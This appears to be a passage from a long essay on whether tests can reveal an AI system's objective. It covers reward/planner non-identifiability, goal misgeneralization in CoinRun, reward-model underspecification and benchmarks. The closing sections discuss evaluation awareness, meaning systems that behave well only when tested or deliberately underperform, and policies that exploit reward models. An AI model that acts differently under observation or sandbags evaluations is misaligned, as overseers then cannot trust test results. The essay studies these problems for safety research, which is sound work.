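Armstrong and Mindermann show that every explanation of behaviour has a reversed twin like this. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observed policy is $\pi = p(R)$. For any planner $p$, they define a reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. It follows that

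$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

If $p$ maximises, then $-p$ minimises, so a maximiser of $R$ and a minimiser of $-R$ act alike. For example, suppose a system scores correct answers −2 and wrong ones 0, and tends to choose the lower score, with the usual logistic noise. It would choose the correct answer with probability 0.88, as model A predicts. A second environment can resolve some ambiguities, but this one remains in every environment.

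Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. The coin agent, for instance, might have no goals and follow a fixed rule. Or its reward function might be copied from its behaviour, so that its only goal is to do whatever it does. Someone who maximises a reward function chosen only because it fits the behaviour can't rule out losing at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

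A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any pair $(p,R)$ that fits the behaviour yields the policy in one short step, by applying $p$ to $R$. Another short step turns the policy into the pair $(p_\pi, 0)$, in which the planner $p_\pi$ always follows $\pi$ and every reward is 0. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs. So for some small constant $c$,

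$$K(p_\pi,0) \le K(p,R)+c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lvert K(-p,-R)-K(p,R)\rvert \le c.$$

The pair with no goals is therefore about as simple as any pair that fits, and the true pair is about as simple as its reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would accept as reasonable is considerably more complex than the simplest ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong pairs.

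The size of $c$ depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the right pair could be the shortest program in a specially chosen language, so they restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversion steps are short. Even a small $c$ can matter, because simplicity priors typically halve a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, so a difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. But which of the two pairs the prior favours may depend on an arbitrary choice of notation, because "choose the lowest score" takes about as much code as "choose the highest score", and a penalty for coins about as much as a reward for them.

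Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture only with informal arguments. They point out that human biases are intricate (one known bias in what people will pay seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine), that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple method of splitting behaviour despite centuries of work on human rationality. These are reasons to think that a reasonable split is complex, but the policy is complex too, and the conjecture depends on whether the split is longer than the shortest description of the policy. If a robot chooses its routes by applying a planner to a reward function, the shortest description of its behaviour on a large map may be that planner and that reward. The pair with no goals would then have to contain both, and would be slightly longer. So a simplicity rule might reject the pair with no goals, though it would still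 give no good reason to reject the reversed pair.

The simplicity rule still fails when it counts running time as well as program length. The pair with no goals runs about as fast as the policy itself. The other artificial pairs can be almost as fast if the planner can skip unnecessary calculations by reading the reward function's code.

A developer who only wants to predict this system's behaviour can safely use either a pair or its reverse, since both give the same predictions. The choice becomes dangerous when the reward is separated from its planner. If a tester infers $-R$ and a developer trains a new system to maximise it, the new system will do the opposite of what the original did.

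### Learning the planner or constraining it

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, since they often agree about each other's motives. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Most people would infer that the student underestimated the work. An algorithm that assumed a bias towards immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant could then delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

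Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the planner from behaviour. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. Because this assumption alone doesn't exclude the reversed pair, they also assumed either that they knew the demonstrator's reward in some tasks or that the demonstrator was close to optimal. Under the second of these, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted its planner and the rewards together.

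The researchers ran both versions on twelve simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds. Some demonstrators were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or noisy. They then measured how much of the maximum possible reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward.

| Assumption about the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
| --- | --- |
| Optimal | 67.0% |
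| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, with the reward known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The network in the last row predicted behaviour best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for the network that started near optimal. Accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence that a tester has found the right objective, unless something also constrains the planner.

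When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning model recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward. The learned planners recovered about 11 points less, because the network only approximated good planning. But the exact model recovered only 8.7% when the demonstrator made random mistakes that the model didn't allow for.

Developers set a system's training objective, but the learned objective may differ from it, so treating the reward as known in some tasks is itself an assumption. Assuming the system is close to optimal would exclude the reversed pair, but it wouldn't separate model A from model B, since a system could pursue either objective well.

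Some departures from optimal planning make the reward easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which one it prefers. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But a tester can infer the agent's preference from this only if they know it is optimistic.

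### Small errors in the assumed decision rule

A tester's assumptions about the planner will rarely be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how much a small error matters. Let $g$ be the true rule that turns a system's reward function $R^*$ into its policy, and $f$ the rule that the tester assumes. The tester infers a reward function $R_h$ that would produce the observed policy under the assumed rule, so that $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. The assumed rule is "ε-robust" if every such $R_h$ is within a distance ε of $R^*$. The definition also requires that the inferred reward is within ε of $R^*$ when the assumed rule is correct, and that the system never produces a policy that the assumed rule could not.

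Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two reward functions are with a STARC distance, which here runs from 0 to 1. They criticise earlier work by Hong and colleagues for using the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards, which can be large when the reward functions rank all policies identically and small when they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), classed two reward functions only as equivalent or not, so it could not distinguish small errors from large ones. Using the STARC distance, they conclude that inferring rewards is highly sensitive to the assumed rule, and that a very mild mistake in the rule can lead to a very large error in the reward.

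When two actions are nearly tied, a small error in the assumed choice model can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a system chooses action 1 over action 2 in 51% of cases. A tester who assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ infers that the reward for action 1 is 0.04 higher. But if a slight habit of choosing whatever comes first adds two percentage points to action 1's share, the system would choose it only 49% of the time without that habit, and its true reward is higher for action 2. If these are the only actions, the inferred reward has the largest possible STARC distance from the true one, because the distance ignores the overall size of rewards. A new policy trained to maximise the inferred reward would choose the wrong action every time.

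A slightly wrong discount factor can do more damage. The delivery robot has a discount factor of 0.9 and takes the warehouse route with a lead of 2.2. Suppose the tester assumes 0.89. With $m$ for reaching the warehouse, $e$ for the final delivery and $d$ for direct delivery, any rewards that satisfy $m + 0.89e - d = 2.2$ then fit the robot's choices perfectly. At the real discount factor, the same rewards give the warehouse route a lead of

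$$m + 0.9e - d = 2.2 + 0.01e.$$

One solution is roughly $m = 890$, $e = -991.9$ and $d = 5$. It gives the warehouse route a lead of −7.7, so a new robot trained on this solution with the real discount factor would deliver directly. The tester can avoid this by limiting the size of the rewards. If $e$ must lie between −10 and 10, the lead is between 2.1 and 2.3.

A mistake about which options a system had is more serious than a wrong value of $\beta$, which only rescales the inferred rewards. Freedman and colleagues found that such a mistake can be catastrophic, as when a tester assumes that an agent could have taken a coin that was out of reach.

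*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong rules led to large errors in the inferred reward, but less wrong rules led to smaller errors. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's conclusion, which concerns the worst case among all rewards that fit. Testers who rely on an approximate rule can repeat the inference with several plausible rules and check whether the same objective ranks first each time.

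### Earman's dilemma

If auxiliary assumptions can be this unreliable, it is less clear that they can settle disputes between theories, as Laudan and Leplin hoped. Magnus discusses John Earman's 1993 objection. Suppose an auxiliary assumption $X$ breaks a tie between theories $L$ and $L'$. If $X$ is open to question, then scientists are really comparing $L$ and $X$ together with $L'$ and $X$ together, not $L$ with $L'$. If they treat $X$ as beyond question, they are being dogmatic, because $X$ also goes beyond the evidence.

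Magnus doesn't think that either option is a serious problem. Replacing a question nobody can answer with an answerable one is a legitimate way to make progress. And scientists can hold an accepted background theory fixed during one investigation and question it in another. A defender of $L'$ may try to replace $X$ with an alternative $X'$ that reverses the prediction. But $X$ is usually connected to other parts of science, so such an $X'$ may conflict with many other observations.

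This answer works well for assumptions about the grader. Suppose correct answers keep beating wrong answers that cite an invented source. A defender of model B could claim that such sources don't convince this grader. But if the grader has accepted similar sources in a hundred earlier cases unconnected with either model, the defender would have to explain those away too.

Assumptions about how the system chooses are harder to check independently, because testers usually learn about a system's planner from the same behaviour they use to infer its objective. Tests of perception and ability, like the door test for the coin agent, help a little, but only if succeeding at them serves the system's objective. Under Magnus's answer, a tester can still hold the planner fixed, but with less independent support than an optical theory gives someone watching a ship.

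### From single theories to whole packages

Some philosophers avoid the argument over $X$ by comparing "total sciences", each of which combines every theory that science accepts at a time, including all the auxiliary assumptions. Quine had written that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". If two total sciences have the same observable consequences, nothing outside them can distinguish them. Carl Hoefer and Alexander Rosenberg therefore concluded in 1994 that Laudan and Leplin's argument doesn't apply to total sciences. André Kukla argued in 1998 that defenders of that argument must show why the move to total sciences fails.

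Magnus replies that a total science is a philosophers' fiction. Scientists always question some beliefs while relying on others, so they never choose between total sciences. It is also unclear what a total science would contain. The claims that all scientists agree on would make up only a small part of scientific knowledge, while a single scientist may believe both relativity and quantum mechanics, which may be inconsistent. There may also be no best total science, just as there is no largest whole number.

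Magnus also objects that a total science already includes the observations, so no evidence is left outside it to compare it with. This seems to be his weakest argument, because two total sciences could include the same observations and disagree about everything else, and it would still make sense to ask whether those observations support one over the other.

A trained system is much better defined than a total science. A complete description consists of its weights (the numbers that training adjusted), the program that runs them, and any stored memory or tools. For a network with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, the weights are a 14-gigabyte file, which the developer has. The developer can compare what the system computes with a separate record of test results. Developers also choose between such complete systems, for example when deciding which version to release. Most of Magnus's objections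 therefore don't apply to trained systems.

But the file doesn't specify an objective. To find one, a tester has to describe the system as a combination of reward function, beliefs and planner, and several combinations may imply the same outputs. Twenty tests reveal every choice made by the system with only 20 possible pairs of answers, but "maximises $R$" and "minimises $-R$" both still fit those choices. More testing can't resolve this, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. So for every trained system described in this way, there are combinations that no test can ever separate, although Magnus doubts that science ever has to choose between such combinations.

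Magnus's practical point still applies to these ties. A tester who assumes that the system isn't a perfect minimiser can predict its behaviour just as well, and can question the assumption if a developer wants to reuse the inferred reward. Testers also have to hold some assumptions fixed, such as that the system behaves in tests as it does in use.

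## New tests that have separated objectives

Given assumptions like these, the choice of test matters far more than the number of repetitions. Researchers have found new tests that separate agents or reward models that looked the same on earlier tests, though it isn't always clear whether the agents or models have different objectives or only make different mistakes.

### How far one result moves the odds

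The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a result changes the odds between two hypotheses. For models A and B, it is 1 on every old pair, so no number of these results changes the odds.

When a correct but unconvincing answer beats a wrong but convincing one, the ratio is

$$\frac{\sigma(2)}{\sigma(-2)} = \frac{1+e^{2}}{1+e^{-2}} = e^{2} \approx 7.4.$$

Each win for the correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of A by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and each loss divides them by the same number. Three wins therefore multiply the odds by $e^6$, or about 403, but two wins and a loss multiply them by only 7.4. Three wins in a row have a probability of 0.68 if A is right and 0.002 if B is right.

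### Choosing the next test

A tester who has listed several rivals can calculate in advance how much a test is likely to reveal about them. Suppose model $i$ has probability $w_i$ of being right and predicts that the first answer wins with probability $p_i$. The expected information gain of the test is

$$G = h\Bigl(\sum_i w_i p_i\Bigr) - \sum_i w_i\,h(p_i), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

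The first term is the uncertainty about the result before the test. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the tester knew which model was right. The difference is how much the tester would learn about the models from the result, on average, measured in bits. Deciding between two equally likely models takes one bit.

The table shows the gain for several tests when A, B and D are equally likely. It omits C, which no pair of answers to the same question can separate from A.

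| Pair of answers | A | B | D | Expected gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and convincing against wrong and unconvincing, no mark | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Correct and unconvincing against wrong and unconvincing, no mark | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Correct and unconvincing against wrong and convincing, no mark | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Correct and unconvincing against wrong and convincing, with the mark | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
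| Two correct and convincing answers of different lengths | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The best test changes as results come in. If the tester tries a convincing wrong answer on an unmarked question and the correct answer wins, the probability of B falls from 33% to 6%. Another test of the same kind would then provide only 0.12 bits of information, while adding the mark would provide 0.47, because the main remaining uncertainty is between A and D.

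The calculation covers only the rivals on the tester's list. Suppose the correct answer was also the longer one in every earlier test, and the system has learned to give 2 points to the longer answer. Comparing two correct answers of different lengths would reveal this, because the longer one would win 88% of the time. But A, B and D all predict an even chance, so the formula gives the test a value of 0, and a tester who relied on it would not run the test.

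The odds alone may not reveal that the list of hypotheses is incomplete. Under A, the correct answer should beat a convincing wrong one in about 88 of 100 tests, and under B in about 12. If it wins 52, the odds favour A over B by $e^{8}$, or almost 3,000 to 1, even though neither hypothesis fits. Checking how well the leading hypothesis fits the results can therefore alert a tester to an unlisted rival, but won't identify that rival.

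### Moving the coin

The coin experiment mentioned earlier comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. During training, the agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" predicted the same behaviour in every training level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end.

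They ran similar tests in three other settings.

| Setting | What went together in training | What the test changed | What the agent did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese and the upper right corner | The cheese was in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | The colour yellow and the shape of a line | The maze held a yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
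| Keys and chests | Collecting keys and opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | There were twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

An agent heading for the end of a CoinRun level picks up many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It suggests that this small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, a tester might conclude from the 59% figure that the agent wanted the coin but often failed to get it.

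The weight of such a result depends on how skilled we assume the agent is. Suppose an agent collects 59 coins in 100 levels, and one that only wanted to reach the end would collect 55.5% of them by accident. If an agent that wanted coins would collect 95% of them, the result favours "go to the end" by a factor of about $10^{25}$. If a less skilled agent that wanted coins would collect only 70%, the factor is about 12. Testers can estimate the agent's skill from its performance on the original levels. They can also put the coin well off the direct route, so that an agent heading for the end rarely touches it.

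Moving the coin did not rule out that the agent's objective might have been to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. An agent with that objective should have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but this agent kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. If the cases were independent, the 95% upper bound on how often it would stop is about 2.6%.

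The same system was trained using an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The objective "move right" therefore fits the agent's behaviour but not its critic's estimates.

A system that stops working in a new environment would also miss the coin. To distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the observed path is if the system pursues some goal with how probable it is if the system follows a fixed rule without one. In a small grid world, they moved the goal, and one policy still went to the goal's old position. The method gave a probability of over 99.9% that this policy was pursuing a goal, compared with 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. They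 acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments, and that it is hard to decide in advance how likely each goal is.

In the game with keys, the agent's mistakes were evidence about its objective. The screen showed the keys it had already collected, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures. This was a mistake of perception, but an agent that pursued only chests would have had little reason to make it.

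Including separating cases in training can also change what an agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to seek coins anywhere. The maze agent changed less readily. When the cheese appeared at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

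CoinRun is good evidence of a different objective in the weaker sense, because the agent stayed skilful and the goal "go right" predicted its behaviour in levels it had never seen. The experiment doesn't show that the agent represented this goal internally.

### Networks that differ only in a random seed

The coin and the end of the level were obvious candidates for the learned objective, but networks can also differ in ways that nobody has described. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied a general form of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it yields models that perform equally well on held-out data like the training data but differently on other data. For example, several networks might detect a disease equally well in scans from the hospital that supplied the training data,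 but differ in accuracy on scans from a new type of machine.

Researchers look for such differences with stress tests, which use data chosen to be unlike the training data. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) lists medical imaging, clinical prediction and judging whether one sentence implies another as areas where researchers have used these tests.

A stress test can separate two models without showing that they have different objectives. Both networks in the hospital example might detect the disease but make different mistakes on blurred scans. A tester can look for a pattern in the disagreements. Suppose two reward models disagree on 100 pairs of answers. If one model chooses the longer answer in 95 of those pairs, it may be rewarding length, and the tester can check this on new pairs. If it chooses the longer answer in only 52, length probably isn't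 the explanation.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal, D'Amour and colleagues (2023) looked for underspecification in reward models. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then turned each language model into a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

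The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. On a task about summarising Reddit posts, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Eisenstein and colleagues then had the models choose the best of 16 answers. At every model size, two reward models built on different language models chose different answers more than half the time, both on the summaries and on a set of conversations with an assistant.

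Some of these differences could be unimportant, because two good reward models may give different answers the top score when the best few of the 16 are nearly equal. The researchers therefore checked how the other reward models scored each model's top-scoring answer. Those built on a different language model scored it much lower than the model that had ranked it first. Random errors could explain part of this gap, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. But reward models built on the same language model overrated the same answers, so at least some of the errors were systematic.

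All 25 models in a group learned from the same preferences, and nobody has described a goal that one seed's model rewards more than another's. Different errors around a shared target therefore seem to explain their disagreement better than different objectives do. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, because a policy trained on a reward model can exploit either. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on these reward models, the models' rankings of the policies' answers increasingly diverged, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was small.

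Model C's offset was also a problem in these experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine five reward models, for instance by taking the median of their scores, but the median is meaningless if each model adds its own offset to the scores for a question. They therefore added a small penalty on $(r_{\text{chosen}}+r_{\text{rejected}})^2$ during training, which pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero. Like EPIC's standard form, this removes the offset by convention, without any test that could show which offset was right.

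Combining five reward models worked better than using one, particularly when they came from different language models. But it didn't remove errors that all five shared, because comparing their scores can reveal a problem only if at least one score differs. Policies trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long.

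### One-word answers and inherited values

Differences caused by random seeds are hard to describe, but the choice of underlying language model can produce a recognisable pattern. Christian and colleagues found such a pattern when they used ten reward models to score every one-token answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. Two of the models came from the same developer, but one was built on Google's Gemma 2 and the other on Meta's Llama 3.2. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first and "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

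The two models also differed in their lowest scores, which the Gemma-based model gave mostly to insults and words for violence and the Llama-based model gave mostly to fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness produced the first pattern and training for helpfulness produced the second. Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, a shared fault that comparing the two models would not have revealed.

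The ten models' token rankings were all positively correlated, but to very different degrees. Models with similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard tended to rank tokens similarly. The underlying language model still had a small effect on the rankings after the researchers controlled for leaderboard position. This suggests that reward models retain some preferences from before they were trained on human choices.

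Testers need few auxiliary assumptions here because they read the scores directly instead of inferring them from choices. They do have to assume that a high score for a word is evidence of how the model scores whole answers. Other features, such as how common a word is, can also affect its score. For the question about the best thing ever, all ten models tended to score more common words higher. After the researchers allowed for how positive each word was, this remained true of only two models for that question, but of eight for the question about the worst thing ever.

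*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tested the difference more systematically by comparing how Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models scored words about agency (individual action and achievement) and communion (relationships with others). Training on more human preferences reduced the bias from the underlying model, while the source of the preferences made little difference. In one family of reward models, though, a striking gap remained after training on more than 630,000 preferences. These models keep more of the original language model than most reward models do, which may explain why its bias persists.

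This is better evidence of different objectives than the experiments with random seeds, because people can describe what the disagreement is about and test it with new words. However, the study covered only two dimensions of value and two families of language model, and a reward model's preference for one-word answers about freedom may have little effect on how it scores an explanation of photosynthesis.

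### Two ways to compute a score

Reward models can come apart even when they start from the same language model and learn from the same preferences. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two ways of computing the score. An explicit reward model adds a small component that turns the network's internal representation of an answer into a number. An implicit reward model uses the probability of the answer itself. Its score is

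$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the trained language model writes answer $y$ to question $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability before training, and $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. An answer scores highly if training has made it more likely.

In one experiment, the questions asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that expressed agreement, which they labelled as preferred, and four that expressed disagreement. They trained both types of reward model on these answers, then tested the models on paraphrases.

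| Test | Accuracy of explicit models | Accuracy of implicit models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original answers, new questions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased answers, training questions | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased answers, new questions | 1.00 | 0.019 |

The figures are averages over four language models with three random seeds each. On the original answers, "prefer agreement" and "prefer these particular sentences" explained both types equally well. The paraphrases separated the two explanations for the explicit models, which still preferred agreement.

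Neither explanation predicts the implicit models' accuracy of 0.02. A model that preferred agreement would have scored near 1, and one that had only memorised the original sentences would have guessed and scored about 0.5. The implicit models instead ranked the paraphrases the wrong way round nearly every time. Razin and colleagues explain that training a model to make one wording more likely can make other wordings with the same meaning less likely, which lowers their scores.

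An implicit reward model is a language model that can write answers as well as judge them, so its weakness might come from having to learn to write good ones. The researchers also tested this explanation, using a puzzle whose answer is a closed route through every point of a network exactly once, which is hard to find but easy to check. On new puzzles, the implicit models told right answers from wrong ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit models' 98.0%. The implicit models couldn't write a single correct route, so learning to judge didn't depend on learning to write.

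With larger, realistic datasets, the explicit models again did better when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. The implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general conversation to mathematics or code. Neither type was more accurate across all the tests, and the pattern matched the researchers' analysis of how each type learns, so the differences were more than scattered errors. It is reasonable to call this a difference in objectives because a reward model's objective consists entirely of its scores, though this assumes that the paraphrases kept the meaning of the originals.

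### What harder benchmarks reveal

Another way to find differences is to write harder questions. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 questions, most of them written by real users and not previously released. For most questions, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones. Models that led the original RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on the new one.

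The format alone could explain much of that drop. If its errors are independent, a reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would rank the right answer above all three wrong ones only about 73% of the time ($0.9^3 \approx 0.73$). A lower score on the new benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model learned the wrong objective.

Models with the same average score can differ on individual subjects. A Llama-based reward model called INF-ORM and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both averaged 76.5 across the six parts of the benchmark. INF-ORM scored 74.1 on factual accuracy and 96.4 on safety, while Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7 and 89.5. The two models would therefore not be equally useful to a developer who cared mainly about factual accuracy. The scores don't show why the models differ. INF-ORM might place less weight on accuracy, or it might be worse at spotting false statements.

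One part of the benchmark contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and tests whether the reward model strongly prefers some correct answers to others. Ordinary accuracy tests leave out these comparisons. If model A scores "red" and "green" equally, and model B differs only in giving "green" an extra point, the two could agree on every comparison between a correct and a wrong answer, so only a comparison between correct answers would reveal the extra point.

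### Training a policy as a test

Developers can also train a policy on each reward model and compare the policies, though this takes more compute and is the step EPIC was designed to avoid. *R-Align* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two language models that act as reward models by writing out a judgement. They scored similarly on several reward-model benchmarks. The researchers then used each to train the same smaller language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests. The one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions.

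Training can separate reward models that look equal on a benchmark, but it can also give similar results for models with different scores. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models. Among those that suited the policy, reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the new benchmark produced policies of similar quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

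Comparing policies can also mislead, as Gleave and colleagues warned, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives an example. Suppose a policy writes correct and wrong answers equally often, and almost never writes a brilliant one. One reward model scores brilliant, correct and wrong answers 1, 0.5 and −0.5. Another scores them 1, 0.05 and −0.05. Both rank the answers correctly, so both have perfect accuracy. But the variance of the policy's scores is about 0.25 under the first model and 0.0025 under the second, so the second gives a much weaker training signal.

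The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$, with other factors held fixed. In the example, the variance is 100 times lower under the second model, so this minimum is about 4.6 times higher. Actual training may take longer.

In an experiment with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, the researchers flattened the true reward without changing how it ranked answers. The resulting reward model had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.256 for the true reward. Learned reward models with variances between 0.314 and 0.630 improved the policy faster, although they ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training questions), one learned model worked better than the true reward. Longer training on a learned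 reward model can reverse this advantage, because the policy eventually exploits the model's errors.

The flattened reward model ranks every pair of answers as the true reward does and differs only in the size of the gap between their rewards. This can change the final policy as well as the speed of training, because a small gap may not outweigh the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A tester who compared only the trained policies might therefore conclude that the flattened model had a different objective.

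The same paper also found that different language models did best with different reward models. Malik and colleagues found that results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lines of language models, even if the reward model scored well on their benchmark. The trained policy is therefore evidence about the combination of reward model and starting policy, so testers comparing two reward models should repeat the comparison with several starting policies.

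Training usually separates reward models more clearly than choosing the best of several answers, because it can move the policy further. Eisenstein and colleagues note that choosing the best of $n$ answers moves a policy at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$ from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. This limit is 1.8 for 16 answers and 3.2 for 64. Training has no such limit. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three types of reward model performed similarly when used to choose the best of several answers, but policies trained on two of them quickly got worse. A larger reward model scored all the results, so this interpretation assumes that it did not share the errors of the other three.

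Training a policy against a reward model can also expose a rival objective that nobody had listed, because training reinforces whatever raises the policy's score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The policy trained on the smallest one raised its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest. A tester could then confirm the small model's preference for length directly by giving it short and long versions of the same answer.

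This search covers only the questions used in training. If none of them contains model D's mark, D gives every answer the same score as A, and training on either leads to the same policy. Only a tester who included the mark, deliberately or by chance, would see a difference.

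## When a system can tell a test from ordinary use

Model D's mark may be something that occurs in ordinary use but not in tests, such as a reply from a live website or a user's reference to last week's conversation. Testers may then never include it, in which case model D would score answers as A does in every test and as B does in some of its ordinary work.

This is an example of evaluation awareness, which is behaviour that depends on cues correlated with being tested. A system can show it without knowing what a test is or intending to mislead anyone. Suppose a language model learned mathematics mostly from neatly typed exam questions, and answers neat questions more accurately than ones full of typing errors. If its testers use only neat questions, its accuracy depends on a cue correlated with testing. Many researchers also use the term for the ability to recognise a test, which a system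 may have without acting on it.

### Test results as a sample of ordinary behaviour

Finding no disagreement between two models in 1,000 trials limits their rate of disagreement to about 0.3% only if the trials are drawn at random from ordinary use. Suppose model D's mark appears on 20% of users' questions but only one test question in 10,000. The chance that 1,000 tests include no marked question is $(1-0.0001)^{1000}$, or about 90%. The tester would probably report a limit of 0.3%, while D applied B's scoring rule to a fifth of users' questions. Ten thousand tests would probably include a marked question, but the tester would learn something from it only if it also came with a convincing wrong answer.

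A test can make a model's behaviour look better or worse than it would be in ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, note that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. It may also deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities.

### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

In 2026, Santos-Grueiro proved a theorem about what tests can show when a system's behaviour may depend on such cues. Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be two hypotheses about a system's objective. Each implies a policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid h,z)$, the probability of action $a$ after the history $h$ when the system observes the cue $z$. The theorem has three assumptions:

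- The tester observes behaviour on only a finite set of histories.
- The policies may depend on cues correlated with testing.
- The two hypotheses imply the same behaviour in every tested case and different behaviour in some other cases.

Under these assumptions, no result from this set of tests can favour either hypothesis. The proof writes out the probability of a complete test run, in which the tester supplies inputs $o_1,\dots,o_t$ and the system responds with actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$:

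$$\Pr(\text{run}\mid\theta)=Q\,\sum_{z} q(z)\,\bigl[\pi_\theta(a_1\mid h_1,z)\times\dots\times\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t,z)\bigr].$$

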